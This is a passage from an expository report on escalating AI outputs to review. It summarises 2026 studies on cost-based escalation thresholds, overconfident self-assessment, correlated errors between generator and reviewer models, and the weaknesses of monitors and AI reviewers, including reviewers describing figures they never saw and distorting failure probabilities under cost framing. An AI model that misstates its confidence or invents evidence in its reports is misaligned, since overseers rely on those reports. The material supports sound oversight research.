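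The brand task resembled the consultants' daily work and the cases BCG uses in job interviews, so a rule to escalate unfamiliar tasks would probably not have triggered a review. The consultants' experience didn't protect them, even though they were free to ignore GPT-4's answer. The study doesn't show how often this happens, since it used a single task chosen to make one model fail, and newer models may well solve it. The researchers found the model's limit by giving it trial cases with known answers, and that method still works. A company would build up a checked record for a new type of task the same way.

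### How well novelty predicts errors

Novelty is more useful for sorting kinds of work than for sorting individual outputs. Researchers trained a simple classifier to tell specialist questions from exam questions. It separated the two sets, but it rated all the specialist questions as about equally unfamiliar, so it couldn't pick out those the model would get wrong. Sending the whole specialist set to review can still make sense, because in an equal mix of the two sets, Qwen3.7-Plus would make 89% of its errors on specialist questions. However, more than half of the answers sent to review would be right.

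The trigger works less well when errors are also common in familiar work. Suppose 20 of the wholesaler's 400 daily invoices come from new suppliers and 10% of those are wrong, compared with 4.7% of the rest. Reviewing every invoice from a new supplier would cover only 2 of the day's 20 errors and delay 18 correct invoices. The reviews would still be worthwhile if an error cost $100, because the clerk's break-even error rate would then be about 6.5%, between the rates for regular and new suppliers. But the company would be accepting 18 errors a day from regular suppliers.

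Familiarity can even cause errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models for this bias with multiple-choice questions. They were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure name and 3% of the time when they chose a famous one, but their confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. When the right answer was "none of the above", they chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time. The drop in accuracy would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, but the wholesaler's agent could make the same mistake by matching an invoice from "Harlow Packing" to Harlow Packaging. A novelty trigger wouldn't flag the invoice, because Harlow Packaging has been a supplier for ten years.

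Most users also cannot find out what a model's training data contained. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls it impractical to estimate the training-data statistics that many detectors need, and uses an approximation instead. Benchmarks also use stand-ins, such as how common a disease is or how popular a product is. These can be poor guides to what a model has learned, because a disease that is rare in patients can be common in textbooks.

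### Reviewers who don't know the subject

A subject that is unfamiliar to the model may be just as unfamiliar to the reviewer. A second model trained on similar text is likely to have similar gaps. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often turn to a model because they lack the knowledge to check its answer.

Such a reviewer has to judge by how convincing the answer sounds. In the consultants' experiment, graders who had not seen the right answer rated the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. Among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than those without it.

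A source gives the reviewer something to compare the answer with. In the longer test by She and colleagues, searching a collection of medical texts raised the older model's accuracy on specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%. The search slightly lowered accuracy on general health and biology questions, where the model was already right 81% of the time. So it helped more on the questions the model knew less about, but about three quarters of the specialist answers were still wrong.

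When an output can be run, a reviewer can test it without knowing the subject. If the agent changes the wholesaler's payment code, an engineer who can't read the old language can run the new version on last month's payments in a closed-off copy of the system and compare the results with the files the bank accepted. This test only covers situations that came up last month.

A specialist costs more but can judge cases that no document or test covers. Suppose 5% of customs declarations for a new country are wrong and an error costs $5,000. A clerk who catches 20% of these errors prevents an expected loss of $50 per declaration for $2 of work. A customs broker who catches 90% prevents $225 for $25. Leaving false alarms aside, the broker saves the company about four times as much after the cost of review, so a novelty trigger should send the declaration to the broker even if the clerk is available.

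## Experiments on rules for deciding what to escalate

A score that predicts errors helps only if it leads to good decisions about which outputs to escalate. The generator can make that decision (a model-chosen trigger), or software can apply a rule that the organisation wrote, such as a threshold from the cost rule (an externally set trigger). Experiments from 2026 test both kinds of trigger, and also whether the rule should measure the chance of an error or the improvement a second opinion would bring.

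### Models that choose for themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models yes-or-no questions with known answers. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

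Each case came with a rule of thumb and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared escalation rates at different accuracy levels, with 250 cases per condition, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The prompt didn't mention costs, so this switching point reflects the model's default trade-off between errors and reviews. Under the cost rule with a perfect reviewer, a threshold of $p$ is right when an error costs $1/(1-p)$ times as much as a review. The last column of the table gives this ratio.

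| Model | Accuracy at which it switches | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite value |

A switching point above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the rule of thumb were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted where it would switch. If the wholesaler replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt, a cautious agent could become one that acts on predictions barely more accurate than a coin toss. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $200, the threshold should be 99%, which none of the eight defaults would suit. The switching points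 are simplifications, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The inferred accuracy was higher than the real one in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was close to its real accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but it was up to 38 points too low on some groups of loans and up to 27 points too high on some groups of comments. Overconfidence was largely independent of reluctance to escalate. Mixtral had the highest inferred accuracy, 97%, but still escalated more readily than most of the other models.

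### Stating the cost of an error

An obvious remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows how often two models' choices matched the cost rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
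|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone, but the two together added 17 points. The reasoning results are less precise because they come from only 50 cases per condition. Even the best combination got about one in eight decisions wrong.

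Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, seemed to solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation: read the accuracy, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film ratings, which were not in its training examples.

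That result depends on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. The share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as escalating. At very high cost ratios, a made-up figure makes little difference because escalating is nearly always the right choice. The model had therefore learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. An organisation would still have to measure that accuracy for each kind of work, and if it has the figure, a line of code can do the same calculation without fine-tuning.

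Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models that had no such figure. A model earned a point for a right answer, lost up to 100 points for a wrong one, and scored zero if it declined to answer. With a penalty of $\lambda$, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, however large the penalty, and explicitly telling them to base the decision on their confidence made no real difference.

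When code applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on the hardest set of questions. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so a model that declined every question would have done better. The rule was right, but the stated confidence it was applied to was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration error of 50 points.

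### Questions that arise during the work

An external rule can't escalate a problem that only the agent has encountered. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when they lack necessary information. The researchers created three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks by removing a fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a language model playing a colleague, which supplied the answer if the question was about one of the gaps.

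With complete information, the four models solved between 75% and 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved between 4% and 24%. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex's covered 14%. On coding tasks, no model's questions covered more than 36%. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 43% and 74% of the questions were unrelated to any gap.

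The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because an agent that closes three of four gaps still fails the task, and because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without asking. But the shares of gaps that agents found are also low, and they don't depend on this all-or-nothing scoring.

Reviewing the request before work starts wouldn't replace these questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could open the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. An organisation therefore needs to let the model decide to escalate some cases, even if it also has external rules. Training may improve those decisions. After practice with rewards for relevant questions, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database work.

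### Separating the estimate from the decision

An AI reviewer can also be told the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, found that this can distort the probability. They collected 720 patches, or proposed code changes, for 360 problems in Python projects, with one patch per problem that passed the project's tests and one that failed. Four AI reviewers estimated the chance that each patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it, without running the code. They also saw a "warning" or "clear" verdict from another model, called the monitor.

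One version of the prompt made both kinds of mistake equally costly. The other made accepting a bad patch ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold:

$$\text{reject if } P(\text{fail}) \ge \frac{1}{10+1} \approx 9.1\%.$$

Changing the costs should change the threshold but not the probability, since the patch is the same. Yet the reported probability for the same patch moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Most of that was ordinary variation, which also appeared when the reviewers saw the same prompt twice. Changing the costs added 2.0 to 6.8 points to this variation, and the 2.0-point increase for DeepSeek could be due to chance.

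The table shows the average loss per problem at 10:1, meaning a loss of 10 for accepting the bad patch and 1 for rejecting the good one. A reviewer that rejects everything therefore loses 1 per problem.

| Reviewer | Extra movement, in points | Loss from reviewer's own decisions | Loss with rule in code, 10:1 prompt | Loss with rule in code, equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
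| Grok-4.3 | 3.8 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 6.8 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 4.9 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than rejecting everything. Moving the rule into code barely helped when the probabilities still came from the 10:1 prompt, but losses were much lower with probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. In a separate set of matched cases, three of the four reviewers reported lower failure probabilities, on average, when bad patches had a higher cost. This is dangerous because a lower probability can bring a bad patch under the threshold. When the monitor's verdict was "clear", Mistral reported the exact threshold printed in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and never reported that number when it wasn't in the prompt.

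The proposed remedy is to ask the reviewer only for a probability, without mentioning costs, thresholds or a decision. Code then calibrates that probability against past results, combines it with the monitor's score and applies the cost rule. With equal costs, this pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per problem, which was better than rejecting everything.

At 10:1, it accepted nothing. To accept a patch, the pipeline needs a failure probability below 9.1%, but half the patches in the test fail. Evidence that moves the probability from 50% to 9.1% must be ten times as common among good patches as among bad ones. The monitor's evidence was far weaker. It cleared 65% of good patches and 45.5% of bad ones, so the failure probability after a "clear" was

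$$\frac{0.455}{0.455 + 0.65} \approx 41\%.$$

The reviewers' probabilities didn't add enough to close the gap. The coded rule therefore prevented the reviewers' serious mistakes but lacked good enough information to approve a patch.

The outcome could differ in ordinary work, where more patches are sound. If only 10% of patches were bad and the monitor performed equally well, a "clear" would lower the failure probability from 10% to about 7%, which is under the threshold. Kudum and colleagues warn against applying the benchmark's acceptance rates to real projects for this reason. They changed the stated cost and the printed threshold together, so the experiment can't show which affected the probabilities.

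Wang and colleagues found that average confidence hardly changed as penalties rose. That seems to conflict with this result, but the measurements differ, and an average can stay flat while individual estimates move in opposite directions. In the patch study, Grok's average barely changed, although its estimate for a typical patch moved by nearly 14 points.

Some working systems already separate the model's estimate from the decision to escalate. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which signals from the model flag a conversation for possible transfer to a person, and a fixed policy in code, which keeps counts from earlier turns, makes the decision. The combined rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* can work the same way, with the model supplying only the estimated chance of success. If the wholesaler's losses change, the company can then edit one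 number instead of testing a new prompt.

### The gain from intervening

A reliable estimate of failure still doesn't show whether a second opinion would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose basing the decision on the gain from intervening. Let $Q_{\text{continue}}$ be the expected value of letting the agent carry on, and $Q_{\text{intervene}}$ the expected value of handing the task over, including the cost of doing so. The gain is

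$$\tau = Q_{\text{intervene}} - Q_{\text{continue}}.$$

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has an 82% chance of failing to match each of two invoices to a delivery. A success scores 1, a failure scores -1, and setting the invoice aside scores 0. Handing the invoice to a clerk subtracts 0.05. In case A, the delivery note is under the supplier's old name, and a clerk who remembers the name would find it 90% of the time. In case B, the note is probably lost, and the clerk would succeed 5% of the time.

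| Case | Agent continues | Clerk takes over | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: old supplier name | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B: lost delivery note | −0.64 | −0.95 | 0 |

The best choice is to hand over case A and set aside case B, but a rule based on failure probability has to treat them alike. Better calibration wouldn't help, because both probabilities are already correct.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gain in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that they could replay exactly. They returned to the same point in a task several times and tried a different action each time. When the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibrating the agent's confidence reduced its calibration error from 46 points to less than one but did not improve decisions. Training the same predictor on the value of handing over instead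 of on failure reduced the average shortfall relative to the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09.

A later test of the idea used 300 new tasks. Two small models from 2024 did the work, and the software could let them continue, hand the task to GPT-5.4 or abandon it. Each handover and each step lowered the score slightly.

| Rule | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Gave up | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
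| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Based on failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Based on value of each action | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |
| Give up at once | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.01 |

The rule based on the value of each action led to more successes with fewer handovers than the rule based on failure risk. It even succeeded more often than handing over every task. But it scored only 0.03 higher than giving up at once, because a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it. That gap would be bigger for an organisation that gains a lot from each completed task.

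The gain was much smaller elsewhere. The new rule reduced the shortfall by 0.03 on a maths benchmark, and the reduction on a question-answering benchmark could have been due to chance. In these two tests, the intervention was the same model answering again with a tool. In the ALFWorld test, the stronger model took over the whole task rather than reviewing it. The results support measuring what a second opinion changes, but they don't show how much a reviewer would change.

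Collecting the training data took about twice as long as running each task once. It also required tasks that the researchers could repeat from the same point. The wholesaler could reread an invoice several ways, but it couldn't pay a supplier twice to compare the results.

### Interventions that make things worse

An intervention can also spoil work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe this with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

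$$pr - (1-p)d,$$

so intervening helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. Suppose 5% of the wholesaler's invoices are wrong, and a clerk corrects 60% of those but introduces errors into 2% of the others. On a day with 400 invoices, the clerk removes 12 errors and adds nearly 8. Below an error rate of 3.2%, the clerk would add more errors than they removed.

In one experiment, a small model watched an agent and predicted whether it would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On a question-answering benchmark, the best version of this setup left one agent's success rate unchanged and lowered another's from 64% to 38.5%. The interventions were crude because the agent learned that it might fail but not why. A reviewer who can point to a specific mistake may be less likely to lower an agent's success rate.

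Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before switching it on. In their ALFWorld pilot, 89% of tasks failed, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures but disrupted 56% of successes. The failure rate was above the break-even rate of 82%, so the rule predicted a benefit, and the success rate on the full set of 202 tasks rose by 2.8 percentage points. A pilot this small can only give a rough answer, because if 11% of 50 tasks succeed, the disruption rate $d$ is estimated from five or six tasks per run.

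Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models working as coding agents on 500 software problems. Predictors of failure that used the agent's work so far had an AUROC of about 0.63. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. An alarm can therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem without indicating whether this attempt has gone wrong.

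The cause of a failure matters because a retry can succeed where an earlier attempt was unlucky, but is unlikely to solve a problem beyond the model's ability. In 45% of all failures, none of the seven models could solve the problem, so passing it to another of them would not have helped. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that predicts failure and restarts the agent, used 15% to 20% fewer tokens. But Shi and Assunção note that its restarts raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. They recommend judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

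### Ranking outputs under a fixed budget

When reviewers can check only some outputs, ranking them by the chance of error can work well if errors are rare. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used a score learned from earlier cases to rank 26,710 judgments made by AI evaluators. The top 5% contained 38% of the errors, and the top 20% contained 75%.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* proposes a broader ranking. Its formula, in different symbols, is

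$$\text{priority} = \frac{w \times a \times h}{k},$$

where $w$ is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, $a$ how readily a reviewer could repair it, $h$ the impact of the error and $k$ the cost of the review. The product on top plays the same part as the loss that review prevents in the cost rule, with repairability in place of the detection rate.

Park, Kim and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They had introduced errors into half of them, for instance by changing a number or reversing "rose" to "fell". With a review limit of 144 answers (20%), ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers and ranking by the formula selected 144. The totals were close because the 360 wrong answers were more than enough to fill the queue. However, about 102 of the errors selected by the formula could be corrected from the available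 evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

Some serious errors fell to the bottom of the new queue. The table shows the repairability and impact values the researchers assigned to each error type.

| Type of error | Repairability | Impact | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
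| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

No answer that overstated its scope was reviewed, although the researchers rated that error as twice as harmful as a wrong number. When they weighted errors by impact, the share of harm left unreviewed rose from 55% under the risk ranking to 67% under the new ranking. A company that adopted the new ranking could fix many small mistakes and still release its most harmful ones without review.

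The study gives no credit for blocking an answer that the reviewer can't correct, but in many jobs blocking such answers is the main purpose of review. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of having misread an invoice total. The error would cost $1,000, a clerk could certainly fix it, and the check costs $2, so the priority is 150. The agent has also summarised a warranty for a customer, with a 60% chance of overstating what it covers. That error would cost $3,000 and the check $10. If the clerk has only a 10% chance of rewriting the summary correctly ($a$ = 0.1), its priority is 18. If the clerk can withhold the summary instead, $a$ becomes 1 and the priority rises to 180, above the invoice's. So $a$ should measure how much harm the reviewer can prevent by any means, including blocking the output or finding a specialist.

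The repairability values are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising both scores behind each value by 0.2 erased the new ranking's advantage. When the researchers changed the scores at random by up to 0.3, the new ranking still led to more repaired errors in 84% of trials. An organisation could replace the guesses with its own records of which flagged errors its reviewers corrected or stopped.

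### Escalating partway through a task

The rules so far compare the options at a single point, but an agent that is still working can also wait for more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a problem of when to stop. A weaker model starts the task. After every token, software updates the probability $b$ that the model will succeed, using signs such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If $b$ falls too low, a stronger model takes over.

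Let $s$ be the stronger model's chance of success, $H$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer, and $m$ the cost of each of the $n$ steps that the weaker model has left. The cost rule, with the cost of those remaining steps added, favours handing over when

$$b < s - \frac{H}{L} + \frac{nm}{L}.$$

This comparison leaves out the option of waiting another step before deciding. Waiting doesn't change the expected value of $b$, but it can reveal whether the model is succeeding, so it is often worth the small amount of computation it takes. In a simulation, the simple rule handed over 68% of tasks, most of them after a single token, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. A rule that included the value of waiting handed over 40% of tasks and used less computation, and 96.0% of the final answers were right. It kept the threshold at 8% or lower until the last step, then raised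 it to 75%.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version with a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks, using two models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. To get about 75% of tasks right, this version needed 30% fewer tokens than deciding only after the weaker model had finished. The saving in money would probably be smaller, because the tokens saved come from the cheaper model but are counted the same as the other model's. The test used only one pair of old models and didn't include the rule that accounts for the value of waiting.

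The stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the weaker one had failed, so even a perfect trigger could have raised the success rate only from 62% to 83%. Early decisions also relied on weaker evidence, since the success estimate had an AUROC of 0.51 (no better than chance) at the start of an answer and 0.76 at the end.

Confident errors are a problem for this method too. In another simulation, Shaikh assigned the same signals as successful tasks to as many as 30% of the failing ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, because the rule left those failures with the weaker model.

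## Experiments on what a second model catches

A trigger prevents harm only if the reviewer finds the error. An AI reviewer can miss the error because the task is too hard for it or because it makes the same mistake as the generator. There are several ways to make the reviewer more independent of the generator, which may reduce these shared mistakes.

### Forms of independence

Song distinguishes four forms of independence between a generator and an AI reviewer:

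- **Fresh context.** The reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the generator did the work.
- **No sight of earlier verdicts.** The reviewer doesn't know what any previous review concluded. In a small pilot by Song, reviewers who could see earlier conclusions simply confirmed them.
- **No subordinate role.** The reviewer doesn't work under the generator, which might encourage it to agree.
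- **A different model.** The reviewer usually comes from another developer.

Zietsman (2026) argues that the reviewer also needs something outside the work to compare it with, such as a specification or a test.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has matched an invoice from "Harlow Packing" to Harlow Packaging. If the agent rereads the match in the same conversation, its reasons for making it are still in its context. A fresh session of the same model doesn't see those reasons but may find the two names just as similar, and so may a model from another developer. A reviewer with access to the company register can see that the two firms have different tax numbers.

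### How shared errors reduce the benefit

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so comparing their answers reveals nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how often this happens. If the models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

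Suppose the wholesaler's agent decides whether the goods on each of 400 invoices have arrived, and is wrong 10% of the time. A second model answers the same question and is wrong 5% of the time. A clerk looks at every invoice on which the two disagree.

| Correlation of errors | Agent's 40 errors that reach the clerk | Errors nobody sees | Correct answers sent to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 38 | 2 | 18 |
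| 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error rates are the same in every row, so a company that tested each model separately couldn't tell which row applied to it. The last row also has the fewest disagreements, which the company could easily mistake for good performance.

A reviewer from another model family lowers the correlation, but that may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. However, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

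The formula explains why the effect is small. In the invoice example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the unseen errors from about 11 a day to 9. Halving the second model's error rate without changing the correlation would reduce them to about 8. The wholesaler might therefore gain more from a more accurate reviewer than from one made by a different company.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. For the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one,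 which this check cannot distinguish from a correct answer.

### How often models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. One of their datasets covered 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random guesses would have matched 33% of the time. On another dataset, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time and would have matched 13% of the time by chance.

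Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A more accurate reviewer may therefore make fewer errors for the wholesaler but share more of them with a good generator.

Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak reviewer can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss errors.

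Studies from 2026 have found similar overlap on other kinds of questions:

- **Law.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- **Forecasts.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.
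- **Rough numerical estimates.** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same small model, and of 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models.
- **Writing systems.** In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's scripts. A rule that reviewed only disagreements would have missed all 172.

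The results for numerical estimates suggest that asking a different model is more useful than asking the same one again, but much less useful than asking an independent expert. Larger panels help less than their size implies. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

In all of these tests, the models answered the same questions separately, whereas a reviewer usually sees the generator's answer. Seeing it may bias the reviewer, but it may also make the task easier, because checking an answer can be simpler than finding one.

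### Two reviews by the same model or by different models

Song's experiment comes closer to actual review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed this work in several ways, including in a fresh session, as did three models from other developers. Each of the ten arrangements was run in 90 sessions, for a total of 900 reviews. The table shows the versions in which the outside models and the fresh session were given only the finished work.

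| Reviewer | Share of planted errors found | Share of findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

Every reviewer missed more than half of the errors. On a score combining the two columns, no outside model was significantly better than a fresh session of Claude.

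Differences were clearer for pairs of reviews. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session found 85 (56.7%). But on the 29 pieces of work where two GPT-5.4 reviews could be compared with the mixed pair, the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

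The gain over two Claude sessions may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, a different model, or both. Song used only one model at each level of capability, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Using a model from a different developer was clearly not enough, since Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors than Claude did.

The two models in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. Working separately in that run, Claude found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. Together they found 57%, compared with the 64% expected if their misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points.

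The records behind Claude's results are weak because they contain no raw model output, only findings that another Claude session copied into files. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files, and describes the other runs as unverified. Results also varied, with the three fresh-session runs finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the highest. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of errors and pairs of Claude sessions found 30% to 43%, so the mixed pairs kept their advantage, but at a lower level.

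The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. Claude scored higher on code and the outside models on tutorials, although Song didn't test whether the differences were significant. In a smaller test, the models checked an analysis of 12 news articles for 43 known errors. GPT-5.4 found 77% over three runs, Claude found 56%, and together they found 86%. But when Song reanalysed older results from another benchmark, a mixed pair of reviewers did no better than two reviews by the same model.

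### Fresh sessions and repeated reviews

Starting a new session is easier than setting up a second model. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) first reported that a fresh session was better than every kind of review that had more context. Song withdrew part of that claim after excluding the unverifiable run and averaging over all the others. A fresh session was still significantly better than a second review in the same conversation, but it was not significantly better than a single review there. The analysis uses the same Claude records as the larger experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.

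The second review in the same conversation found fewer planted errors than the first and raised slightly more false alarms. An organisation that asks an agent to "check again" may therefore get more reported problems without any extra protection against errors.

Song cites stronger evidence for a fresh start from a 2026 study in which Tsui tested 14 open-weight models. The models often left errors in their own output uncorrected but fixed identical errors in text presented as someone else's. They did not reason at length before answering, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

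### Instructions to compare specific details

A reviewer can miss errors even when it has everything it needs to find them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers submitted to a 2026 conference. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still reported 2.25. The evidence against each error remained in the paper's text or figures.

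With an ordinary request for a review, the two models found 12.1% of the errors, and neither noticed any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" where the tables showed an improvement. They found 22.2% of the errors when asked to compare the abstract's numbers with the results, and the claims about figures with the figures.

Supplying the figures led the models to find fewer errors and give higher scores. When they received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures they had never seen. They scored papers between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 on average, including papers that human reviewers scored 3.4 on average.

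The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind the best current ones, so 12% is probably too low an estimate for a new reviewer. The benefit of telling a reviewer what to compare is more likely to carry over to newer models. For the wholesaler, "compare the account number with the supplier record" is a better instruction than "check this invoice".

General instructions to be careful can waste money. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic tested prompts for a customer-support agent. Telling Claude Opus 5 to "verify twice" made it look up the order a second time for every refund. The second lookup used the same source as the first, so it was not an independent check.

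### Reviewing without a specification

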